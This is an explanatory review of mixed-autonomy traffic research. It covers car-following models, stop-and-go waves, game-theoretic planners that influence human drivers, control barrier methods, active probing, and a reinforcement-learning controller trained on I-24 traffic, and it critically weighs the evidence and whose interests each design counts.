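# How a few automated cars change human driving: influence, accountability and evidence in mixed-autonomy traffic research

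## How a few controlled cars change the driving around them

Mixed autonomy is traffic in which computers control some of the vehicles and people drive the rest. Researchers study it partly because the change from human-driven to automated traffic will take a long time, and partly because a few computer-controlled cars might reduce braking, fuel use and delay for everybody on the road. On a crowded road, such a car mostly affects how other people drive. When it slows, the drivers behind it have to slow too, one after another.

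This dependence extends further in stop-and-go traffic than in light traffic. *Characterizing and distinguishing free and jammed traffic flows* (Tadaki, 2016) analysed the speeds of cars circling an indoor track. With few cars, a car's speed was unrelated to that of any car more than one or two places away, but in stop-and-go traffic the speeds of all the cars on the track were correlated.

A controlled vehicle is a car in which an algorithm sets the speed, and sometimes the steering, even if a person sits at the wheel. Surrounding drivers are the people driving near it who have no part in the project. The penetration rate is the controlled vehicles' share of all vehicles on the road. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) mostly work with rates of 5 to 10% in *Flow*, a software framework for training traffic controllers in simulation.

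Many of these controllers are optimizers, which choose their actions to raise a score calculated by a reward function. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error which actions raise the score. In one of the Flow experiments, a learning controller drives one of 22 simulated cars on a single-lane circle. Its reward combines the average speed of all 22 cars with a penalty for accelerating. Simulated people drive the other 21 cars, so the controller can do well only by changing how they drive.

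A principal is the person or body whose goals a system exists to serve, and who may direct or stop it. Real drivers in the position of those 21 might well gain from a higher average speed, but this would not make them principals, because the research team wrote the formula and the drivers could neither change it nor switch off the controller.

Sadigh observes in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that the industry usually models people as outside disturbances, much like moving obstacles. Mixed-autonomy research instead assumes that people respond to what a car does and that a designer can plan for the response.

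### How drivers follow each other

To plan for the response, a designer needs a description of it. Traffic engineers use car-following models, which are formulas that give a driver's acceleration from the driver's own speed and the movement of the car ahead. A widely used one is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) set out in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. In words: a driver speeds up towards a preferred speed when the road is clear, and brakes when the gap to the car in front is smaller than the driver would like. The desired gap grows with speed, and grows further when the driver is closing in on the car ahead. As a formula:

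$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ the preferred speed on an empty road, $s$ the actual bumper-to-bumper gap, $s^*$ the desired gap, and $\Delta v$ how fast the driver is closing in on the car ahead. The remaining symbols describe the driver's habits: maximum acceleration $a$, comfortable braking $b$, the time gap $T$ the driver likes to keep (distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed), and the gap $s_0$ left when standing still.

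Treiber and colleagues set $T$ at 1.6 seconds (German authorities advised 1.8), $a$ at 0.73 m/s², $b$ at 1.67 m/s² and $v_0$ at 120 km/h. With these values and a typical standing gap of 2 m, a driver doing 20 m/s (72 km/h) behind a car at the same speed settles about 36 m back. If the car ahead suddenly slows by 1 m/s, the desired gap grows by about 9 m and the driver starts braking at roughly 0.4 m/s².

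Only two quantities in the formula, $s$ and $\Delta v$, depend on the car ahead; the rest depend on the driver following it. When a controlled vehicle changes speed, it changes both quantities for the driver behind, who receives no message and need not know that a computer is involved.

### When a small dip grows

Drivers respond late, or too gently at first. A driver who brakes a moment after the car ahead loses some of the gap and must go slower than that car for a while to get it back, so the next driver has to slow down even more. A line of cars has string stability if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car; otherwise, the disturbance grows.

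Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, express string stability through the ratio $\Gamma = \tilde V_{i+1}/\tilde V_i$, the disturbance in a follower's speed divided by that of the car ahead. If the ratio stays below one for both slow and fast fluctuations, disturbances shrink as they pass down the line of cars. Treiber and colleagues show that traffic in the IDM is less stable when drivers accelerate sluggishly, keep short time gaps or are willing to brake hard instead of early. Traffic is stable when the road is nearly empty or extremely dense, and unstable in between.

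Suppose, for illustration, that a car briefly slows by 1 m/s and each following driver deepens the dip in speed by 5%. The dip grows to about 1.8 m/s after 12 cars and 3.2 m/s after 24. Now suppose the twelfth follower is a controlled vehicle that absorbs most of the dip by keeping a longer gap, passing on only 0.2 m/s. Twelve cars further back, the dip is under 0.4 m/s instead of 3.2 m/s. Everyone behind the controlled vehicle brakes less without having chosen to. *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli, 2023) treats this as an example of sparse control, the mathematical problem of steering a large group by acting on a few of its members. The same methods apply to models of crowds, flocks and opinions.

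Automatic speed control does not by itself damp speed changes in traffic. Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models with adaptive cruise control (ACC), a driver aid that holds a set speed and slows to keep a distance from the car ahead. They fitted a mathematical model to each car using data from more than 1,200 miles of driving, and the fitted models were string unstable for all seven cars at both the shortest and longest following settings. They then ran seven identical cars in a line behind a lead car, all with ACC on at the shortest setting. When the lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph, the 6 mph dip grew to 25 mph by the last car. That car fell below its ACC's minimum speed, and control returned to the driver. The dip grew by an average of about 23% per car, far more than in the made-up example. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph.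 Gunter and colleagues did not compare the systems with human drivers, and they note that ACC might still amplify disturbances less than people do.

The 5% rule is too simple in another respect. In *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014) put 25 human-driven cars in a line on a suburban road in Hefei, China, and asked the leader to hold a constant speed. Speeds varied more towards the rear, by over 20 km/h in some runs. This variation grew by about the same amount per car when the leader was slow, and by less with each car when the leader was faster. The IDM and three other standard models wrongly predicted that it would grow by more with each car.

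Jiang and colleagues trace the mismatch to the assumption that a driver has one preferred gap for each speed. One driver in the experiment kept a nearly constant 25 km/h while the gap ahead went from around 15 m to more than 30 m. When the researchers let the time gap in the IDM vary randomly between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds, the simulated growth matched the measured growth well. If drivers keep adding variation, a disturbance starts to build again directly behind the controlled vehicle, and its calming effect fades sooner than the compounding example suggests.

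Other researchers have similar reservations about the model. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey of the field, that rule-based models such as the IDM reproduce important overall traffic patterns but struggle to capture how drivers differ and adapt. The IDM also ignores the type of vehicle ahead, which may affect how real drivers behave. After a driving-simulator experiment in which 63 people shared a motorway with varying numbers of automated trucks, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* that models let following behaviour depend on the type of vehicle ahead and differ from driver to driver. Because IDM drivers are designed not to crash, a simulation full of them is also poorly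 suited to testing whether a controller makes collisions more likely.

### Jams without a bottleneck

This would matter less if jams came only from accidents, roadworks and merging lanes. Some traffic engineers have held that they do, and that a jam with no visible cause has one that nobody has looked far enough to find.

In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan put 22 cars on a flat circular track 230 m around, with no junctions, lane changes or obstacles, and asked the drivers to hold a steady 30 km/h, according to *An accident?* (2008), a news release on the experiment. The cars started evenly spaced. Small differences in speed grew as they passed backwards from driver to driver, until some cars briefly stopped. This is a stop-and-go wave, a band of slow traffic that travels backwards through a line of cars, often with no visible cause. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental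 traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that in the same series of experiments, traffic flowed evenly for roughly ten minutes before the jam formed.

A larger follow-up showed that whether jams form depends on how crowded the road is. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) had 52 college students take turns driving identical cars around a 314 m circle inside a baseball stadium, with between 10 and 40 cars on the track. Traffic ran smoothly with up to 25 cars, could either run smoothly or jam with 28 to 30, and jammed with more than 30. The threshold lies between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre, just below the density of about 96 on Sugiyama's track. In one session with 30 cars, the jam moved backwards at about 20 km/h, close to the speed observed on real expressways.

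These experiments show that ordinary driving is enough to cause a jam, but not that most jams start this way. Treiber and colleagues note that traffic on real motorways mostly breaks down just upstream of a bottleneck. The result also depends on how people drive. On the first day in the stadium, the students drove so cautiously that speeds did not become more uneven as cars were added, and Tadaki and colleagues left most of that day's data out of their analysis. This sensitivity to how people drive is encouraging for mixed-autonomy research, because a car that changes how people follow each other might prevent a jam.

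### Four channels of influence

Influence here means any change in what a person does that a controlled vehicle or system causes, intended or not. Such a vehicle or system can influence a driver in four ways.

The most basic channel is physical, since a follower must react to the speed of the car ahead and the gap to it. The IDM formula describes this channel, and Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) first used a single car to damp a stop-and-go wave on a ring through it, in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes the attempt to do the same with 100 cars on a highway near Nashville. The follower can keep a longer or shorter distance, or change lanes, but cannot ignore a slower car ahead.

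A controlled vehicle can also make a manoeuvre meant to make another driver respond. In Sadigh's example, the car starts edging into the next lane, and a driver there slows down to let it in. To plan this, the controller must predict how that particular driver will respond, and it chooses the manoeuvre because of that prediction. The driver may close the gap instead, in which case the controller needs another plan.

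Signs and advice work through what a driver reads or hears. Wu and colleagues list traffic lights, road signs and toll booths among the things a controller could operate instead of a car. In the IDM, a lower speed limit reduces $v_0$, the driver's preferred speed, whereas a controlled vehicle ahead changes only $s$ and $\Delta v$. Drivers usually know that a sign is meant to change their behaviour, and many disregard it.

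Finally, the routes that controlled cars take can affect even people who never see one. Sadigh describes two highways to the same destination, one shorter and therefore crowded. If an operator sends some automated cars along the longer road, the shorter one gets faster, and other drivers looking for the quickest route adjust in response. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) builds on the same difference between people, who choose selfishly from local information, and an operator, who can coordinate automated cars across the whole system. The operator's influence grows as automated cars make up a larger share of traffic.

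Studies that use the same channel can still show very different things, so it helps to ask of each one what influence the designers sought, for whom they sought it, and how anyone checked that it worked. The makers of the cruise controls that Gunter and colleagues tested presumably sought no influence, yet the last car in the line still slowed by 25 mph. A reward function based on average speed can rise while some drivers' trips get longer. The tests also involve very different drivers, including simulated ones that obey the IDM, students asked to hold 30 km/h, and commuters on their way to work.

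## Mathematical models of cars that plan through human reactions

A planner that treats other drivers as moving obstacles predicts where they will go and keeps out of the way, so its car tends to wait and merge behind everyone. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, made the prediction depend on what the controlled vehicle itself does. Their planner solves two problems, one inside the other:

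$$u_A^* = \arg\max_{u_A} R_A\big(x, u_A, u_H^*(x,u_A)\big), \qquad u_H^*(x,u_A)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x,u_A,u_H)$$

Here $x$ is the current position, speed and heading of each car, and $u_A$ and $u_H$ are the steering and acceleration of the controlled vehicle and the human driver over the next few moments. $R_A$ and $R_H$ are their reward functions, and "arg max" means the action with the highest reward. The second formula gives the driver's best response to a plan. The first gives the plan with the highest reward for the controlled vehicle, taking that response into account.

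Suppose a driver is close behind a controlled vehicle, which would score 5 by keeping its speed. Slowing lowers its score by 1, but the score rises by 4 if the driver changes lanes. The driver's scores below are invented to fit this example.

| Controlled vehicle | Driver | Driver's score | Vehicle's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps going | Stays | 6 | 5 |
| Keeps going | Changes lane | 5 | 9 |
| Slows | Stays | 2 | 4 |
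| Slows | Changes lane | 3 | 8 |

A planner that assumes the driver will stay whatever the vehicle does compares 5 with 4 and keeps going. A nested planner first predicts the driver's response to each action. The driver stays if the vehicle keeps going (6 beats 5) and changes lane if it slows (3 beats 2), so the planner compares 5 with 8 and the vehicle slows. The vehicle would get its best outcome, 9, if it kept going and the driver changed lane, but the driver has no reason to do that. Nothing forces the driver to change lane when the vehicle slows, but the driver still ends up with 3 instead of 6, and $R_A$ does not include that loss unless the designers add a term for it.

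The result also depends on an accurate prediction. If the driver changes lane with probability $p$, slowing is worth $4+4p$ on average, which exceeds 5 only when $p$ is above $1/4$.

### Turning a game into a reply

In a full game between an automated car and a human driver, each would try to influence the other without knowing the other's reward. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, the doctoral thesis that sets out the method at length, gives two reasons for assuming instead that the driver only responds to the car: solving the full game is computationally infeasible for continuous steering and speed, and people do not work out game-theoretic equilibria in everyday tasks. The simpler version is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower picks the best response. Rahmani and colleagues call the leader's advantage "commitment power", as when a car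 edges forward to claim the right of way.

The simplification still assumes that the driver knows the vehicle's actual plan, since $u_H^*$ is a response to that plan, which the driver cannot see. Sadigh argues that the plan covers such a short time that a person can extrapolate it. The vehicle also carries out only the first step of each plan, then measures where both cars are and plans again, a method called model predictive control. This limits the damage from one bad prediction, though the next prediction comes from the same model of the driver. Sadigh accepts that the model would not work well against a driver who is trying to beat the car.

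Working out a fresh reply for every candidate plan is slow, so the planner also calculates how the reply would shift if the plan changed slightly. At the driver's best reply, a small change in $u_H$ no longer improves $R_H$, so the slope $\partial R_H/\partial u_H$ is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_A} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_A}$$

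A hypothetical driver who prefers to travel at 30 m/s but cares three times as much about matching the speed of the automated car ahead has the reward $R_H = -(v_H-30)^2 - 3(v_H-v_A)^2$. Its second derivative with respect to $v_H$ is $-8$ and its mixed derivative is $6$, so the formula gives $6/8 = 0.75$. For each 1 m/s that the automated car slows, this driver slows by 0.75 m/s. The planner uses such slopes to improve its plan step by step, which finds a good plan near the starting guess but not necessarily the best one overall.

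### Estimating the driver's reward

A driver's $R_H$ can't be observed directly, so it must be estimated from data. Sadigh writes it as a weighted sum of five features: distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, alignment with the road, and distance from the other car. The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a reward that would explain observed behaviour. The method treats people as noisily rational, with the probability of a manoeuvre proportional to $e^{R_H}$, so a manoeuvre that scores one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely. It then picks the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

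The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars on preset routes. The basic method uses this person's weights for every driver. The five features also omit much that might matter to a driver being held up, such as being late or disliking being cut off.

To aim at a particular effect, the designers add a term to $R_A$. For example, subtracting the square of the driver's speed rewards the controlled vehicle for slowing the driver down, so it merges in front. With a reward for the driver's sideways position, the vehicle blocks two lanes and the driver moves to a third. At an intersection, it backs up slightly so that the driver goes first. The optimization produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them, so a designer who reads the reward function may not know in advance what the car will do. In a driving simulator, ten people mostly shifted in the intended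 direction, but by less than the model predicted.

### Sorting cars into lanes to raise capacity

*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) applies nested planning to increase the capacity of a whole road. Two automated cars in a row can drive closer together than any pair that includes a human driver, so more cars fit on the road when more of the automated cars are grouped into closely spaced lines, called platoons.

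Let $L$ be a car's length, $h$ the normal gap, $\bar h$ the short gap between two automated cars, and $\alpha$ the automated share of a lane. If the cars arrive in random order, a gap is short only when the cars on both sides of it are automated, which has probability $\alpha^2$. The average car then takes up $L+h-\alpha^2(h-\bar h)$ of road. If all the automated cars are together, this falls to $L+h-\alpha(h-\bar h)$. Lazar and colleagues give an example with $L=4$, $h=30$ and $\bar h=11$, presumably in metres. With half the cars automated, the average car takes up 29.25 m in random order and 24.5 m with perfect grouping, or about 34 and 41 cars per kilometre of lane, respectively.

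For cars in random order, Lazar and colleagues prove that the best arrangement has at most one lane that mixes the two kinds of car, and that the worst is the same mix in every lane. They also derive how many lanes should be fully automated:

$$m=\left\lfloor \frac{\bar\alpha\, n\,(L+\bar h)}{L+h-\bar\alpha\,(h-\bar h)}\right\rfloor$$

where $n$ is the number of lanes, $\bar\alpha$ the automated share of all traffic, and the brackets mean rounding down. With the example distances, a three-lane road on which half the cars are automated gets no fully automated lane, because the automated cars pack too tightly to fill one. At 60% it gets one.

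Assigning cars to lanes and ordering them perfectly can at most double capacity compared with an even random mix, and doubling it would require cars of zero length with no gap between them. With the example distances, the maximum gain is about 20%. Most of that seems to come from sorting cars into lanes, since by the same formulas, grouping the cars within the one mixed lane of a three-lane road adds at most about 6% more. A 20% gain would still matter on a busy road. In a standard formula where congestion delay grows with the fourth power of the ratio of traffic to capacity, it would cut that delay by about half.

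But a lane cannot become fully automated while people are driving in it. The scheme therefore has three phases:

1. The automated cars move to their assigned lanes, squeezing into small gaps by counting on the drivers behind to slow down.
2. In each lane meant to be fully automated, an automated car with a human driver behind it slows down until that driver gives up and moves to the right.
3. The automated cars in the remaining mixed lane form platoons, with more manoeuvres of the same kind where a human driver is in the way.

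Lazar and colleagues say that optimizing $R_A$ "can implicitly *manipulate*" what the human-driven car does. They make the remark in a technical passage on why they need a leader and a follower, and don't discuss it further. The word fits the second phase rather well, because that phase relies on the driver's impatience, and the driver cannot know that the slow car ahead is trying to clear the lane. Their capacity formula counts cars, so it includes no penalty for pushing a driver into a slower lane.

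Lazar and colleagues tested the scheme on 20 simulated cars on a two-lane road. Capacity was mostly between the random-mix baseline and the theoretical best. It was closer to the best when few cars were automated and closer to the baseline when many were, which they attribute to planning for one automated car and one paired driver at a time. The simulated drivers maximized rewards from Sadigh and colleagues' earlier work, which was also the source of the planner's model of drivers. The simulation therefore tests whether the manoeuvres together produce a better arrangement when drivers respond as predicted, but gives almost no evidence about whether real drivers would respond that way. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that differences between real people could have a large effect on the results.

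### Writing a driver's speed as a constraint

In Sadigh's method, the desired effect on the driver is one term in a score, which the planner can trade off against the other terms. Chari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, make it a condition the controller must satisfy. To keep a driver's speed at or below $v_{max}$, they define $h = v_{max}-v_H$ (unrelated to the gap above) and require the controlled vehicle to bring $h$ to zero or higher and keep it there.

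They do this with a control barrier function, a tool that engineers normally use to keep a machine out of dangerous states. The function $h$ is positive in the permitted region and negative outside it, and the controller enforces

$$\dot h + p\,h \ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $p$ is a positive number chosen by the designer. Say a driver is doing 30 m/s, the target is 25 m/s, and $p$ is 0.1 per second. Then $h=-5$, so $h$ must rise by at least 0.5 m/s every second, which means the driver has to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. As the driver gets closer to 25, the required braking shrinks, and after ten seconds the excess is at most 1.8 m/s. A driver already down to 22 m/s may speed up, but by no more than 0.3 m/s².

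The controller has no access to the driver's brakes, of course. Chari and colleagues assume that the driver follows the IDM, the car-following formula given earlier, so the driver's acceleration $a_H$ depends on the gap and on the speed of the controlled vehicle ahead. Differentiating once more brings in the vehicle's own acceleration $u$:

$$\dot a_H = \lambda + \frac{\partial a_H}{\partial v_A}\,u$$

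where $v_A$ is the vehicle's speed and $\lambda$ collects the terms that do not involve $u$. The requirement on the driver becomes a linear inequality in $u$. An IDM driver accelerates less behind a slower car, so in this example the inequality sets an upper limit on the controlled vehicle's acceleration. The controller then picks the gentlest acceleration that satisfies it. Chari and colleagues borrowed the approach from work on robot dogs herding simulated sheep, where the barrier marked out an area the sheep must not enter.

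Lane changes are harder because they happen all at once. The model driver moves over when the next lane has enough space and the car ahead in it is faster by some margin, so the controller influences the lane change through those conditions. In one of nine demonstration scenarios, two controlled vehicles travel in neighbouring lanes, each with a driver behind it, and adjust their speeds until the driver on the right has room to merge between the two cars on the left.

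Two larger simulations, of 100 trials each, tested the framework on practical goals. In one, controlled vehicles sorted drivers on a three-lane highway by preferred speed, and average speed was higher after two minutes than at the start. This comparison is weak because there was no control group and the controlled vehicles also adopted the highest preferred speed in their lane once the sorting was done. In the other, a controlled vehicle tried to calm an aggressive driver who was following too closely. The follower's driving was significantly less jerky than in a control condition where the vehicle drove normally.

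Chari and colleagues present guaranteed safety and convergence as an advantage over game-theoretic methods. "Safety" here means that the driver is in the state the designer wanted, so avoiding a crash requires a separate constraint. They also assume that the driver's parameters are known and that some acceleration within the vehicle's limits satisfies every constraint at once, and the guarantee holds only if both assumptions are true. The method does not require a rational driver, since the modeled driver does not maximize anything, but it does require one who follows the Intelligent Driver Model with the assumed parameters.

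### Probing a driver to learn the numbers

Watching drivers may not be enough to find those numbers, because a driver stuck behind a car doing 20 m/s looks much like a driver who wants to do 20 m/s. In active probing, the controlled vehicle does something that different types of drivers would respond to differently.

Sadigh's thesis does this by adding a reward for information. The planner assigns a probability to each type of driver, and the reward is the expected fall in entropy, which measures the planner's uncertainty about the type. Suppose an attentive driver brakes nine times in ten when a car nudges into the lane, and a distracted driver only once in ten. If the planner starts at even odds, either response makes one type 90% likely and reduces uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47. Driving straight on gives the planner no information, because both types would respond the same way.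 *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that probing identified driving style and attention much better than passive watching.

Probing is also risky because a distracted driver may not react to a car nudging in. Sadigh found that the planner's ordinary reward for avoiding crashes and reaching a goal did not always prevent unsafe behavior. In some cases the controlled vehicle came dangerously close to the other car, collided with it or left the road.

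*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes a planner that probes a driver's preferences before trying to influence the driver. The planner starts with 30 equally likely guesses at the driver's preferred speed. It alternates five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing, and each time it searches for the actions that would change its current beliefs most. In the first scenario, the simulated driver prefers 25 m/s but starts 100 m behind a controlled vehicle doing 20 m/s. After 50 seconds, the planner estimates the preferred speed at 23.56 m/s with probing, compared with 19.86 m/s with passive watching.

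The controlled vehicle then blocks the driver if the estimate is above a cutoff of 23 m/s. It waits for a wide gap in the inner lane and slows in front of the driver, who moves over. The driver's speed rises by 20.04%. If the vehicle only watches passively, the estimate never reaches the cutoff, so the manoeuvre never begins.

That figure comes from a single scenario with one set of driver parameters. It also depends on the cutoff, which falls between the two estimates. The controlled vehicle was itself the obstacle in the driver's way, so much of the gain consists of getting past a car that was going slower than the driver wanted. The merge also disadvantages the cars in the inner lane, which have to adjust their speed.

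In the second scenario, a lane is ending and the controlled vehicle has to open a gap that the driver behind will accept. Probing puts the preferred distance at about 48 m, while passive watching puts it at about 109 m. Real cars at that speed on a Los Angeles highway averaged about 42 m. With the better estimate from probing, the vehicle opens a smaller gap, and the surrounding cars have to accelerate and brake about 38% less in total. This reduction is better evidence for probing than the speed gain, because both versions carry out the manoeuvre and differ only in their estimate of the preferred distance.

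Wang and colleagues assume that a driver's preferences stay the same, and suggest dropping that assumption in future work. If people learn to recognize a probe, the planner will get less information from their reactions about how they normally drive.

### Damping waves, with and without feedback

Damping stop-and-go waves requires a much simpler model of people. A controlled vehicle absorbs a dip in speed by leaving a longer gap, which works whether the drivers behind it are patient or in a hurry. The vehicle's designers need to know roughly how people follow the car ahead, but not which lane they want or how they would weigh one manoeuvre against another. If the designers get the details wrong, the car will probably damp the wave less than they hoped, whereas a nested planner that misjudges a driver may cut in front of someone who has no intention of slowing down.

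Molnár, Hopka and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Rings on Highways*, distinguish two ways of doing this. A vehicle that responds only to traffic ahead "influences" the traffic behind it, a narrower use of the word than elsewhere in this field. A vehicle that also receives data from the traffic behind and adjusts to it "controls" that traffic. For the second kind, they add one term to an ordinary ACC controller:

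$$u_0 = \underbrace{\alpha\,(V-v_0)+\beta\,(v_1-v_0)}_{\text{response to the car ahead}} + \underbrace{\beta_B\,(v_{-N}-v_0)}_{\text{response to a car behind}}$$

The controlled vehicle's speed is $v_0$, the speed of the car ahead is $v_1$, and $V$ is the speed that suits the current gap. The last term draws the controlled vehicle's speed towards $v_{-N}$, the speed of a human-driven car $N$ places back that transmits its speed by radio. The first car responds to the last one, as it would on a circular track, which explains the name "virtual ring".

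The difference shows up in the ratio $G$ of the last car's speed disturbance to the lead car's. Without feedback, $G = T\,\Gamma$, where $T$ is the share of a disturbance that the controlled vehicle passes on and $\Gamma$ is the amplification by the drivers behind it. If ten drivers each amplify a dip by 5%, $\Gamma$ is about 1.63, and the vehicle has to pass on no more than 61% of the dip to keep the last car from braking harder than the first. With feedback, the ratio becomes

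$$G=\frac{T_F\,\Gamma}{1-T_B\,\Gamma}$$

where $T_F$ and $T_B$ describe the vehicle's response to the car ahead and the car behind. The new denominator lets the designer reduce the disturbance further, but a badly chosen $\beta_B$ can bring it close to zero, and then the feedback makes the disturbance grow.

In Molnár and colleagues' simulations, a quarter of the cars had to be automated before the last car braked no harder than the lead car. With feedback, one controlled vehicle (a penetration rate of about 8%) and one transmitting car among 12 did better. The transmitting car also used 6 to 8% less energy when it was at least 14 places back, which gives its driver a reason to take part. This feedback works only if somebody behind the controlled vehicle has the equipment and shares the data, whereas most of the influence studied in this field needs no one's agreement.

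The simulated drivers are identical and never change lanes, but Molnár and colleagues point out a problem with real circular tracks. A controlled vehicle that slows down on a ring eventually slows every car, including the one ahead of it, whereas on a straight road it falls behind the car ahead. A controller that works on a ring by lowering the overall speed may therefore do less on a highway.

Sadigh's planner also uses feedback in Molnár and colleagues' sense, because it measures the driver's position and speed before making each new plan. It uses those measurements to influence that one driver towards a chosen action, which also requires a model of the driver's preferences.

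### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly keeps the game-based approach but changes the model of the driver. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) drops the assumption that the leader is fixed. Its simulated driver arrives at an intersection intending either to go first or to yield, and may switch after watching the controlled vehicle. A driver who comes to believe that the vehicle will go first becomes more likely to yield. The planner therefore searches for a path that changes the driver's belief about what the vehicle will do, accounting for the driver's possible intentions both before and after the driver reconsiders. A separate constraint keeps the predicted probability of an unsafe approach below a set limit.

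In simulation, the vehicle gets the driver to give way while staying within that limit. The modelled driver can change intention, but only by a fixed rule. The vehicle also starts each planning round as if the driver had no idea whether it would go or yield, although a real driver who had just watched it accelerate towards the junction for two seconds would have some idea.

Computation also remains a problem. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists nested optimization as a drawback of leader-follower models, and Lazar and colleagues needed a computing cluster for 20 cars. Rahmani and colleagues add that rewards are hard to specify and that people do not reason to unlimited depth. A leader-follower model assumes that the driver takes only one step of reasoning and gets it right.

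*A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) drops the fixed leader. In a Nash equilibrium, each driver's plan is the best response to everyone else's, so the controlled vehicle has no built-in right to move first. Sadigh had set aside this kind of equilibrium as too slow to compute and unlike how people drive. One argument for it is that people expect automated cars to recognize their intentions and behave understandably, and may refuse to share the road with cars that do not.

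## Simulations in which learned controllers steer simulated drivers

The planners described so far use an explicit model of the driver, whereas a controller trained by reinforcement learning has no such model and learns by driving among simulated people. Assumptions about people still matter just as much, but they are built into the simulator, and it is hard to tell from the trained controller which ones it depends on.

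Most early simulations of this kind, from about 2017 to 2021, used small invented roads with few cars, such as the 22-car circle in Flow, figure-eights, roundabouts and simple crossings. Real highways are messier, and simulating one in detail takes a lot of careful tuning. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided most of that work by replaying recorded traffic.

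### A controller trained behind recorded traffic

The recordings show how cars' speeds changed along Interstate 24 (I-24) near Nashville, Tennessee. In a one-lane simulation, the front car replays one of these recordings, followed by one controlled vehicle and then 24 simulated drivers. The simulated drivers obey the IDM, with settings that make waves grow whenever traffic is slower than 18 m/s (about 65 km/h). The controlled vehicle is meant to pass on less of the front car's stopping and starting.

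A lead car that replays a recording cannot respond to anything, but this does little harm because a car on a highway mostly influences the cars behind it.

The team trained the controller on random 50-second pieces of four recordings. They chose recordings full of waves because the controller would have had nothing to smooth in free-flowing traffic. They then tested it on six other recordings in full.

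The controller's inputs are its own speed now and over the past half second, the speed of the car ahead, the gap, two gap limits, and a suggested speed for its current position and for points 200 m, 500 m and 1 km ahead. The suggested speeds come from average speeds for stretches of highway about half a mile long, which the company INRIX broadcasts about once a minute with a three-minute delay. None of these inputs describes the cars behind. Any adjustment the controller makes for them comes from training, and it would not be able to detect it if real followers behaved differently from the simulated ones.

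A neural network turns the inputs into an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s², and two fixed rules can override it:

- The safety rule brakes at the full 3 m/s² when a collision with the car ahead is six seconds away or less. For this calculation, it exaggerates the controlled vehicle's speed by about 13% plus 1 m/s.
- The gap-closing rule accelerates at 1.5 m/s² when the gap reaches 120 m or six seconds of driving, whichever is longer.

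With both cars at 10 m/s, the safety rule applies when the gap is below 14 m and the gap-closing rule when it is above 120 m. The network can set any gap in between, whereas an IDM driver with Treiber and colleagues' settings would stay about 18 m back. The controlled vehicle uses this extra room to absorb waves.

Training took about six hours on 90 processors. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), runs the simulation many times and adjusts the controller slightly to favour actions that led to more reward than expected. A second network, used only during training, estimates the expected reward. It receives information that the controller lacks, such as the miles travelled and fuel burned so far.

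### Whose interest each term counts

The reward at each moment is a sum of four penalties:

$$\text{reward}=-\big(0.06\,\bar F+0.02\,a^2+0.6\,L+0.005\,\tau\big)$$

$\bar F$ is the average rate at which the controlled vehicle and its 24 followers burn fuel, calculated with a formula fitted to a Toyota RAV4. $a$ is the controlled vehicle's acceleration. $L$ is 1 when the gap to the car ahead reaches a limit that triggers one of the override rules, and 0 otherwise. $\tau$ is the controlled vehicle's time gap in seconds, which counts only when the gap is over 10 m and the speed is over 1 m/s.

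| Term | Weight | What it penalizes | Whose interest it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 0.06 | Average fuel use of all 25 vehicles | 4% the controlled vehicle's, 96% the followers' |
| Acceleration | 0.02 | Hard braking and accelerating by the controlled vehicle | Its occupants' comfort, and indirectly fuel |
| Gap limits | 0.6 | Gaps so short or long that an override takes over | The controlled vehicle's |
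| Time gap | 0.005 | Long time gaps in front of the controlled vehicle | The controlled vehicle's, though shorter gaps also help traffic behind |

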